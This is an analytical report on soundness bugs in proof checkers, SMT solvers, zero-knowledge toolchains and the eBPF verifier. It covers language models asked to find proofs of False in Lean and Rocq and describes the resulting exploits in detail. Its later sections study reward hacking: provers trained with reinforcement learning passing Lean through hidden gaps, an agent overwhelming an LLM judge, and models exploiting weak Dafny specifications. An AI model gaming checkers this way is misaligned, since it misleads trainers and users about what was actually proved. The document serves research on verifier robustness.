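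SMT solvers need the same scrutiny because verification tools such as Agni rely on their answers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) took existing formulas and replaced one operator with another that accepts the same kinds of values, such as < with ≤. They gave each new formula to two solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one solver reported that the formula could be true and the other reported that it could not, one of them was wrong.

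In about a year, developers confirmed 819 distinct solver bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs. Some soundness bugs make a solver report a solution where none exists, while others make it miss a real one. If a tool uses a solver to search for counterexamples and the solver wrongly reports that there are none, the tool presents unsound code as proved. Comparing two solvers' answers can't reveal a mistake that both make.

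### False witnesses in zero-knowledge toolchains

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they ran a program correctly without revealing their private data. A toolchain compiles the program into constraints, which are equations that every correct run must satisfy. The person running the program produces a witness, a record of the program's inputs, intermediate values and outputs. If the witness satisfies the constraints, the toolchain can produce a proof that other people will accept.

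If the compiler leaves out a constraint, a correct run still satisfies the remaining ones, so honest users notice nothing. But a dishonest user may be able to prove a computation that never happened, which in a financial application could allow withdrawals that the program was meant to forbid.

Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, test for this by supplying evidence that they know to be false, a method they call adversarial witness injection. They run the same program on two inputs, *I*₁ and *I*₂, that give different outputs, *O*₁ and *O*₂. They then combine the two records:

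false witness = [*I*₁, a mixture of intermediate values from both runs, *O*₂]

The program is deterministic, so *I*₁ can never lead to *O*₂. Whatever the intermediate values are, a sound toolchain must reject this witness.

One hole was in Noir, a language for writing such programs. A library routine calculated a point on an elliptic curve and returned its two coordinates and a flag for a special case, the point at infinity. A test program correctly returned 42 for input 1, which produced an ordinary point, and 123 for input 0, which produced the point at infinity. The false witness combined the input and coordinates from the first run with the flag and output from the second. Noir accepted it because no constraint connected the flag to the coordinates. Noir's developers have fixed the bug.

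Changing a witness at random rarely works, because the change usually breaks some unrelated constraint, so the toolchain rejects the witness. Watzinger and colleagues therefore alter a single use of one input, so that the two runs agree up to that point, and then try several ways of mixing the later values.

Tests of four toolchains, Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir, found 13 bugs. Five were soundness bugs, six were completeness bugs, and two were both, so seven affected soundness. Six of those seven were found when a toolchain accepted a false witness, and the seventh through a crash. One of the soundness bugs in Noir earned a bounty of $70,000. An earlier tool, Circuzz, uses only valid runs, and with the same testing budget it detected none of the failures that the false witnesses revealed.

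Testing with false witnesses also misses some errors. The hole that appeared as a crash came from a compiler step that wrongly removed type conversions before the toolchain generated any witness, so the supposedly correct runs were already wrong. Combining two such runs can't expose the error, because neither shows what the source program should have done.

### How to read the counts

The studies count different things, so their bug totals are a poor way to rank these checkers. Agni reported 62 violations in kernel 5.12. Each violation pairs one operation with one of the five descriptions, so a single mistake can count five times. The 62 violations came from 16 operations. If range analysis was about as large then as in 5.19, there was one violation for every 34 lines, a rate that reflects the unit of counting more than the code. Sun and Su counted root causes instead, and found 12 soundness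 bugs, or about one per 1,700 lines.

That is nearly twice the one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines found in the study of early Java browsers that Appel's group cited. This doesn't show that the eBPF verifier is worse than a 1990s browser. Sun and Su had a purpose-built oracle and a month on a large server, and they counted only bugs that earlier testing and proofs had missed.

Rates over time are also hard to compare. The 184 soundness bugs in SMT solvers average about 15 a month, close to the 12 that state embedding found in the verifier in one month. But the solver figure covers two much larger programs, and it depends on how quickly developers fixed the bugs that tests kept triggering, since a known bug can hide others. The number of users also affects the rate, though mainly for bugs that ordinary programs trigger.

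Watzinger and colleagues measured how much luck affects whether testing finds a bug. They took five bugs that false witnesses had originally exposed and that had since been fixed, and tried to find each one again in ten separate runs, each using one processor core for up to seven days. Two of the bugs turned up in all ten runs, with median times of about one and a half hours and four hours. A third turned up in nine runs, after a median of three days. A fourth turned up in only one run, and the fifth in none. The tool was capable of finding the last two bugs, but a week of testing without finding them would have been poor evidence that they did not exist.

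A low bug count can mean that a checker has few soundness holes or that it has not been searched much. The overlap between the bugs that different searches find helps distinguish the two. State embedding exposed 15 bugs in the eBPF verifier, all of them new despite years of automatic testing, which adds to the earlier signs that different searches of this verifier find different bugs. Auditors later reported more, though some of those may have entered with new code. None of this evidence suggests that nearly all of the verifier's bugs have been found.

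These searches also took fairly little computation. Building the tools required expertise, but running them for a month on one server or a few hours on one core was enough to find serious holes. An AI system that could run such a tool would not need to work out a soundness hole from the checker's source code.

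## AI systems asked to break proof checkers

Specialists built Agni, Buzzer and state embedding to test one checker, the eBPF verifier. In 2026 several people used language models, a more general tool, to look for a proof of False in a proof assistant. They succeeded more than a dozen times between March and August, getting Rocq, Lean or one of Lean's independent checkers to accept a contradiction. People chose the targets and often guided the work, so the results show what a model can do with someone who knows the subject and wants it to succeed.

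### How Lean and Rocq check a proof

Lean and Rocq are programming languages as well as proof assistants. In both, every proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. For example, a proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the number has it. The proof kernel checks a proof by checking the program's types, so it is a type checker like those for Java and Rust, but for a much more expressive type system. False is a type with no values, so a proof of False is a program that the kernel accepts as producing a value that cannot exist.

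Users rarely write these programs in full. In Lean they write shorter source text, which a component called the frontend translates for the kernel. They can also write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel, skipping the frontend's checks. The kernel therefore has to reject malformed definitions itself.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers knew of periodic soundness bugs in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features, and chose simpler foundations partly to avoid similar bugs. They also advertised several external checkers as a safeguard. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history, though few people may have tried to break it.

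Far more people would now notice a broken Lean kernel. Lean's developers (2026) count over 250,000 installations of its editor extensions and list AWS, Google and Microsoft among its users. The official kernel is written in C++. Independent checkers for the same rules include nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

### Stérin's search in March

Tristan Stérin already knew that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was good at writing valid proofs. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) describes experiments with Yannick Forster in which the model received a prompt and no further human input. It proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof about BB(4), the longest time that a four-state Turing machine can run before it halts. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It also completed an 18-page university assignment.

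In March, Stérin asked the same model to break the checkers. Over about 72 hours, it produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean. It found none in Lean's official proof kernel.

Before this, Rocq had averaged about one critical bug a year. Seven in three days is roughly 850 times that rate, but the comparison overstates the model's ability. The older rate depends on how many people were looking for bugs. The first determined search of a checker can also find bugs that have built up over many years, so a second search of the same length would probably find fewer.

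The model also had hints from experts. An expert who knows which Rocq features have caused trouble before can eliminate most of the search by naming one. Measuring the model's contribution would require runs with and without hints, on the same version of Rocq and with the same budget. That contribution matters less to a host than to somebody evaluating the model, because an attacker can also consult an expert or read Rocq's public list of past bugs.

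The model's failure to break Lean's official kernel was weaker evidence for the kernel's simpler design than it seemed. Lean's developers maintain a public collection of test proofs, called the arena, and run many checkers, including some older versions, on each proof. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, from early 2026, accepts test proofs for at least three of the faults that people found that summer. Unless Stérin tested a much older version, the kernel already had those faults in March and the model missed them.

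### Two Lean bugs in July

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel was missing a test for leftover variables. To check a statement about every number, the kernel introduces a name, say *n*, for an arbitrary number and examines the statement for *n*. This name, called a free variable, has a type but no value, and it makes sense only during that check. If it remains in a finished definition, it amounts to an unjustified assumption.

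The kernel already rejected leftover free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but it did not check for them in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), the fix extends the existing rule to opaque definitions.

An attacker gains almost nothing from this bug, since any metaprogram that can exploit it already has simpler ways to cheat. The bug doesn't affect comparator, the tool that the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

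The next bug was more serious, and it first appeared as a solution to the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem that is nearly a century old. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted it, and it contained no *sorry*, the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug to Lean's developers. The disproof showed nothing about Collatz sequences, because one could prove the conjecture from the same contradiction just as easily.

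The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Here the tree type is nested inside the list type. The kernel deals with this nesting by generating an auxiliary type that combines the two, then checking the auxiliary type.

The outer type may have parameters, just as a list type has a parameter for the type of its elements. A phantom parameter is one that none of the type's fields mention. The kernel left phantom parameters out of the auxiliary type it generated. It then checked the auxiliary type without examining those parameters, which could contain expressions that broke the type rules.

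According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the false proof contained an expression that took a component from a value of one structure as though the value belonged to an unrelated structure. Amin and Tate produced the same kind of type confusion in Java, with a program that also relied on type parameters that did not correspond to any data. Java's written rules allowed the confusion, whereas Lean's rules forbid it but the kernel omitted a check that they require.

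Lean's developers write in a postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that they had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The frontend checks phantom parameters, so ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, and a metaprogram had to send the definition directly to the kernel. But unlike Hulin's bug, this one worked even through comparator, which people use as a precaution against dishonest proofs, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026).

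The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a separate bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developer had recently fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests the timing arose because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

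If the model had seen the report, it discovered only one of the two bugs itself. Combining them would still have taken skill, because the expression that Lean's kernel failed to examine had to be one that nanoda wrongly accepted. It is hard to judge how much of this skill was the model's, since "AI assistance" can mean anything from tidying up a human's idea to doing nearly all the work.

The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the false disproof, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Lean has.

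The bugs also drew attention to the rest of Lean's kernel. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, lists twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness. Lean's developers classify five as fixes for soundness problems, including the bugs Hulin and Kumar found, and a sixth as a possible soundness fix. Two of those five problems could have let a bad proof past comparator.

One of those two was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned how the kernel recognises propositions. A type's level is a number that separates propositions, which have level 0, from other types. Lean's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* explains that an affected kernel checks only how a type's level is written. The kernel therefore missed a proposition whose level was a more complicated expression equal to 0, as if it could recognise 0 but not 5 × 0. A different mistake in recognising propositions became known within two weeks.

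### Three reports from OpenAI in August

On 21 August Lean's developers released fixes for three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using unreleased OpenAI models. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) call the method "AI adversarial testing". Two of the bugs were in the kernel and the third was in the runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for the official kernel and compiled Lean programs.

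#### Equality that depended on the order of questions

The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. It does this by computing, for example by reducing 2 + 2 to 4. The check is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C.

To save time, the kernel put expressions that it had found equal into groups. After it had compared A with B and B with C, all three were in one group. The result of comparing A with C then depended on what the kernel had compared before:

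- A = C, tested on its own: no
- A = C, tested after A = B and B = C: yes

The danger came from a part of the kernel that checked twice whether A equals C and depended on getting the same answer both times. Either answer seems harmless by itself. "Yes" is correct, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. "No" is a failure of completeness, which is normally just a nuisance.

That part generates recursors, the functions behind proofs by induction. In an induction on numbers, the user supplies a step that turns an assumed proof for *n*, the induction hypothesis, into a proof for *n* + 1. The kernel works out the recursor's type and its computation rule in separate passes. The type specifies which arguments the step accepts, and the computation rule specifies which arguments it will get.

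According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the crafted input made the kernel's equality test succeed in the pass for the type but fail in the pass for the rule. The type therefore allowed for four arguments, including the induction hypothesis, but the rule supplied only three. Whatever came next took the place of the missing hypothesis despite having the wrong type, which was enough to derive False.

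The kernel checked its groups only if two expressions had the same hash, a number computed from an expression to speed up comparisons. The two passes would therefore disagree only if the input used names that gave matching hashes in one pass and different hashes in the other. A user would be extremely unlikely to choose such names by accident.

According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from this one issue, so false proofs can outnumber the underlying bugs. The seven false proofs that Stérin obtained in Rocq may also come from fewer than seven bugs.

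The kernel now stores results for individual pairs of expressions instead of merging expressions into groups. Lean's developers also made it check the recursors it generates, which it previously installed unchecked. That check would catch a recursor whose type and rule don't match, whatever the cause.

#### Data hidden in a proof

Another of Selsam's reports concerned the boundary between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, because all that matters is that a proof exists. This is safe only if programs can't extract data from a proof. If two proofs of one proposition contained different bits, 0 and 1, extracting the bit from each would show that 0 = 1, because the proofs count as equal.

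Before Lean's kernel lets a program take a field out of a value, it checks whether the value is a proof. It simplifies an expression that describes the value's type and compares the result with Prop, the type of all propositions. If the simplification got stuck before reaching a definite answer, the kernel used to treat the value as ordinary data and allow the extraction instead of rejecting the input. The eBPF verifier had a similar bug, CVE-2021-4204, in which it skipped the bounds check because a size was missing.

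Several tests in the arena exploit this fault. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* combines it with the unreliable equality test, so that the same type counts as a proposition in one place but not in another. Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* performs the forbidden extraction without using the stored comparisons, by substituting a proof of one proposition for a proof of an equal proposition.

Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, an exploit that OpenAI's models generated, recovers the hidden data through a recursor instead of extracting a field directly. A repair that only tightened the rule on extracting fields would not have stopped it, so finding variants of a known fault can be as useful to a checker's developers as finding the fault. The developers' repair rules out the last two variants because the kernel now rejects a type if it can't determine whether the type is a proposition.

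The developers then had to make the same repair in another file, which contained its own copy of the faulty test despite a comment with instructions to use the shared version. Developers of the eBPF verifier similarly corrected the code for signed bounds but overlooked the same kind of mistake in the unsigned code.

#### A counter that wrapped round

The third report described a memory bug in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object and frees the object when none are left. The count was stored in 32 bits, so it could wrap around if an object had enough references. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and whatever replaced it in memory could cause the kernel to accept a proof of False.

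The exploit required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which many ordinary workstations have. The developers' solution is to freeze an object's reference count when it overflows. The runtime then never frees the object, which wastes some memory but keeps every reference valid. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected.

All three faults can be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input. Lean's developers say the faults matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who check only their own work. By the standard in Lean's manual, the first group includes anyone who accepts unreviewed proofs from a language model.

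### Holes around the proof kernel

A valid proof about a program may not cover everything that runs when a computer executes it. An experiment on lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format, illustrates this. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct without human help. They proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

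*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in the spring of 2026 in which a Claude agent attacked a program verified in Lean. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it learned that the code had been proved correct. The agent had tools for fuzzing and for detecting memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executed the code nearly 106 million times, and wrote 48 test files by hand based on past vulnerabilities in zlib.

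The agent found no memory error in the verified code. It did find one underneath, in the function that Lean's runtime uses to reserve memory for arrays. This function adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping to the requested size. If the request is one less than 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, while the rest of the program runs as if it had the full amount. A fix was pending when the experimenter published the result. The agent also found that lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had written any proofs, used the sizes stated in a file without checking them and could run out of memory.

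The overflow is not a proof of False, and it doesn't make the theorem about lean-zip wrong, because the theorem describes an ideal program and assumes that the C++ code containing the memory error is correct. A fault in the runtime can still endanger proofs in general, because the official kernel depends on it. Selsam's report about the reference count shows how a memory error in the runtime can lead to a proof of False.

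The security firm Trail of Bits found a contradiction between Lean's logic and its compiler while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the contradiction to a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and separate compiled code that runs faster. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

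Lean's `native_decide` feature lets a user settle a question by running compiled code and adopting the answer as an axiom. One proof could then show that the piece was empty, and another that it was not. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Anthropic had recently announced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, which correctly applied an axiom it could not check. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one includes an entry for `native_decide`. A host that refuses such axioms would have rejected the proof, but one that checks only whether Lean accepted the theorem would have missed the problem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected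 the remaining mismatch within five days.

The official kernel also depends on the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August. Lean's developers replaced that version in the same release that fixed Selsam's three bugs. They also limited the size of the numbers the kernel will compute with, so that an untrusted proof is less likely to exercise rarely tested cases in the library.

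### What the people contributed

The people who found these soundness bugs were better prepared than most attackers would be. *Lean4Lean* credits a 2017 external checker for Lean to a Selsam, presumably the same person who reported bugs for OpenAI. Stérin's model had expert hints. The lean-zip experimenter supplied suitable tools and decided what the agent should and shouldn't know. Trail of Bits, a company that reviews code, came closest to finding a contradiction by chance, though its staff were using the model to look for bugs.

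These cases can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to find a soundness bug in a given time, because people who search and find nothing rarely report it. Stérin's null result for Lean's official kernel is an exception. Release notes list the bugs that developers fixed, but not how many attempts it took to find them or what those attempts cost.

Opus 4.6 found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March, but by August people using newer models had found several bugs there. Better models are a plausible reason, consistent with Breitner's explanation of the Collatz timing. But the searchers, their methods and probably their budgets also differed. Each published bug may have helped the next search by showing which parts of the kernel were weak. Lean's developers fixed one error in recognising propositions shortly before Selsam's reports led them to fix another, though it is unclear whether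 either discovery influenced the other.

Proof assistants are also unusually convenient targets for a language model. A model may be wrong when it claims to have found a vulnerability, but running the checker on its proof of False shows whether the exploit works. In the arena, version 4.28.0 of Lean's kernel takes between 39 and 65 milliseconds to accept each of the proofs that exploit the Collatz bug, the equality fault and two variants of the proposition fault. A model can therefore try an idea, learn at once whether it worked, and try again without asking a person to judge it. Developers can dismiss a mistaken report almost as quickly.

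Reports about other checkers can take much more work to assess. Solar Designer (2025), in *Linux kernel*, published a list of eleven eBPF vulnerabilities that a researcher called van1sh had reported that July. One would supposedly let an ordinary user gain root access by bypassing the verifier's path pruning. Van1sh claimed to have working exploits for all eleven, but the message that reached Linux distributions contained only summaries, so its readers could not confirm the claims.

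The report announced two critical vulnerabilities in one sentence and eleven in another. This inconsistency doesn't show that the claims were false, and van1sh attributed them to automated testing and manual review and didn't mention a language model. But the eBPF maintainers could not settle the claims by running a file through a checker, as Lean's developers can with a proof of False. Models' success at breaking proof kernels may therefore overstate how well they would do against the eBPF verifier or the Rust compiler, where it is harder to tell whether an attempt has worked. A good oracle, such as state embedding, would partly solve this problem.

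The searches are even weaker evidence of what a model would do when nobody has asked it to find a soundness bug. Exploiting the equality fault took two disagreeing passes and carefully matched hashes, which is a lot of work for a generator that only needs an ordinary theorem accepted. Looking for such a fault would make sense only if a valid proof were harder to produce, or impossible.

As with Rust's issue 25860, a generator can exploit a published hole without having to discover it. The arena describes each of these faults in detail so that developers of other checkers can test for them. A host that still uses Lean 4.28.0 without a second checker would accept the false proofs today.

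## AI systems that pass a checker falsely without being asked to

In the 2026 searches, people told models to look for soundness bugs. A model might also learn to exploit one because its training rewarded the result, even if nobody asked for this or noticed it. This would be reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend.

### The selection argument

Laboratories often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Proof checkers are convenient scorers because they are automatic and give a definite answer. The argument that such training will produce false proofs has four premises:

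1. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts.
2. A soundness hole allows acceptance without the work of a valid proof.
3. Out of enough attempts, some will pass through the hole by chance.
4. Training then makes attempts of that kind more common.

None of this requires the model to understand the hole or to intend to deceive anybody.

Some laboratories train provers by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by giving each proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

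Whether exploiting a soundness bug saves work depends on the bug and the task. Even an exploit as laborious as the one for the equality bug in Lean's kernel can be easier than finding a valid proof if the model can hardly ever find one.

Chance enters through two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds honestly, and *p* the chance that it passes through a hole. Then:

false share of acceptances = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

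If *p* is one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of honest success (*q*) | False share of acceptances |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| One in a million (equal to *p*) | 50% |
| 0 (the task is impossible) | 100% |

These numbers are illustrative, since *p* varies with the model, the checker and the task. The hardest tasks are the most exposed, even though the hole is equally easy to hit in every row. The false share grows only because honest successes become rarer. Impossible tasks are common in practice, because people who translate mathematics into Lean sometimes write a false statement by mistake.

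Training also involves many attempts. In each step of its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model attempted 256 problems 32 times each, for a total of 8,192 proofs. If *p* is one in a million, a false proof would pass about once every 122 steps, or about four times in a 500-step run.

A few false passes among millions of attempts may seem too rare to matter, but a common training method gives rare successes extra weight. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, which compares attempts at the same problem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the formula. Leaving out a small constant, it is:

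advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The higher an attempt's advantage, the more strongly training pushes the model towards it. If *k* out of *n* attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((*n* − *k*)/*k*). In a group of 32, that is 1 if half the attempts pass and about 5.6 if only one does. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0, so an impossible problem has no effect on training until a false proof passes. Training then pushes the model towards that proof as strongly as the method allows.

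Even so, the false route may not spread. The model gets one strong push toward it but thousands of weaker ones from honest proofs, and most training methods limit how far a single update can move the model. To spread, the route also has to work on other problems. A trainer can reduce the danger by choosing problems that the model sometimes solves, as DeepSeek did for its reinforcement learning.

However, DeepSeek's training also included expert iteration, a stage that concentrated on problems the model had not yet solved. Whenever Lean verified a proof of one, DeepSeek added the proof to the training data. By the arithmetic above, the share of accepted proofs that are false should be highest on these problems.

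### False proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek released two versions of its prover at the end of April 2025, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Ren and colleagues tested both on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems. To DeepSeek's surprise, the small model solved 13 that the large one had not.

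Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues noted that the small model often used certain facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The large model's proofs did not use them. The paper included two examples of this apparent skill.

Lean users examined the examples the next day in a forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025). They discussed how both proofs relied on a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it. One participant ran the proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete. InfoQ (2025) quoted similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI.

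Lean's `apply?` tactic is meant for people who are still working on a proof, and searches the library for a fact that would settle the current goal. If it can't settle the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean then normally warns that the theorem contains a `sorry`.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains why the warning didn't appear. The tactic inserted its placeholder without reporting an error. A second mistake in the proof, a mismatch in the levels of its types, then made Lean stop before it sent the theorem to the proof kernel, so it never got as far as issuing the warning. Software that treated the absence of errors as success counted the theorem as proved.

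Participants in the thread disagreed about what to call this. Jason Rute thought an AI agent had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected to the term "soundness bug", which Lean users reserve for faults in the kernel, and Eric Wieser called it a user-interface bug. The kernel was not at fault, because the theorem never reached it. But the reward in training depended on the whole checking system, and if that system accepted such proofs, it had a soundness hole. Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0.

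Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs to this fault, one from the miniF2F benchmark and two from PutnamBench. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one solution, but was more suspicious of the PutnamBench results.

A later audit suggests he was right. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) reran the small model on 659 PutnamBench problems using Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault. They used Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted theorem, because a hidden *sorry* appears in that list. If a proof also contained a known suspicious construction, they removed the construction and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

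| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | False solutions | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Direct sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

Tree search breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the promising ones. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to tree search, because direct sampling produced them too.

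With direct sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added five apparent solutions, only one of which was valid. Each row comes from a single run, so the exact numbers could easily have been different, but the formula predicts this pattern. The first attempts solve most of the problems that the model can solve honestly, so later successes come increasingly from problems where *q* is tiny.

Other results in the audit show that difficulty alone isn't enough to produce false proofs that pass. The small model solved few problems in two physics benchmarks, but none of its accepted proofs there were false. In one of the benchmarks, it produced the suspicious pattern for only one of 200 problems, and Lean rejected those attempts. Vamshi and Yang think the model didn't know enough formal physics to build a proof in which the trick would work. In the formula, *p* was close to 0.

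Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no false proofs on any of the four benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Kimina-Prover may never have received a reward for this trick. In May 2025 a Kimina developer reported that the project's checking server had flagged one of DeepSeek's examples as incomplete. However, Vamshi and Yang used a version of that server, and it accepted false proofs of the same kind.

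Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran a small test on 20 benchmark problems whose statements were unprovable because of translation mistakes. DeepSeek's small model and a Kimina prover solved none of them. After the statements were corrected, the models solved three and two, respectively. Any success on the original versions would have been false, so trainers could plant such statements among real problems to detect false passes.

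The audit could have missed some false proofs, because a proof that exploited a bug in the kernel itself might show no unusual axioms. In the 2025 thread, Rute said that even the list of axioms would have shown nothing suspicious for DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof in the older version of Lean.

It is also uncertain how the model learned the trick. Training may have amplified something the model first found by chance. Two facts fit this explanation: the small model used the trick often while the large one apparently did not, and the small model learned partly from proofs collected during expert iteration. Confirming it would require data on how the frequency of the trick changed during training. According to Vamshi and Yang, DeepSeek's technical report describes the exploit, so DeepSeek has presumably revised its original account, which described a newly discovered skill.

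### Whether training spreads a false route

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with a different kind of checker. The experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions based on policies written as code. They rewarded it using a verifier they had deliberately made too lenient. An exact verifier also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect training.

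When judged by the exact verifier, models trained this way did worse than models trained on the exact reward. The difference appeared in every repetition and was statistically significant in most. Models trained with a second lenient verifier, built differently, did even worse. These results support the premise that reinforcement makes a false route to passing more common, at least for one task, one size of model and one training method. They are weaker evidence about a hole that only one attempt in a million would reach.

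*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes training experiments that used the benchmark's verifier to reward an agent. In some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model that judged part of each answer, which then accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this unintended behavior by adding a style check.

A language model acting as a judge is much easier to confuse than a proof kernel. It may also accept slightly more confusing answers slightly more often, which would let a model in training improve its exploit gradually. A proof kernel rejects an exploit that almost works, so the model gets no reward for coming close.

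Other research is consistent with the prediction about hard tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that coding agents often exploit the tests when their task is impossible. It also cites earlier work in which more capable models exploited a faulty reward more, and the increase was sometimes sudden.

Trainers can look for such faults by fuzzing a verifier before using it for training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes. The faults the paper targets are often simple. For instance, a code verifier might run only the tests that the model can see, or accept printed output as evidence that a program works.

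### Weak specifications and other shortcuts

Models trained on formal verification have exploited weak specifications more often than unsound checkers. Several studies used Dafny, a programming language in which each program comes with a formal specification and an automatic solver checks whether the program meets it.

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks in Dafny. A program that passed verification earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. A program earned nothing if it changed the original specification or used certain commands to skip verification. On 265 other tasks, the model's average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

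The score had risen partly because some specifications required almost nothing. Tan examined the model's answers to five of the tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Dafny correctly accepted both programs. The gaps were in the specifications, which the model had not changed. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden command. The cowbell program did neither, so a hack rate of zero would not rule out programs like it.

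Tan then used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful and not too easy. Training on these tasks, with feedback from Dafny between attempts, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. The gain is smaller than in the first experiment, but more of it probably reflects real ability.

The first run called Dafny about 200,000 times, and Tan reports no soundness hole. This is weak evidence that none could be found this way. If *p* were one in a million, fewer than one in five runs of that size would contain a false pass. Tan also inspected only a small sample of the programs.

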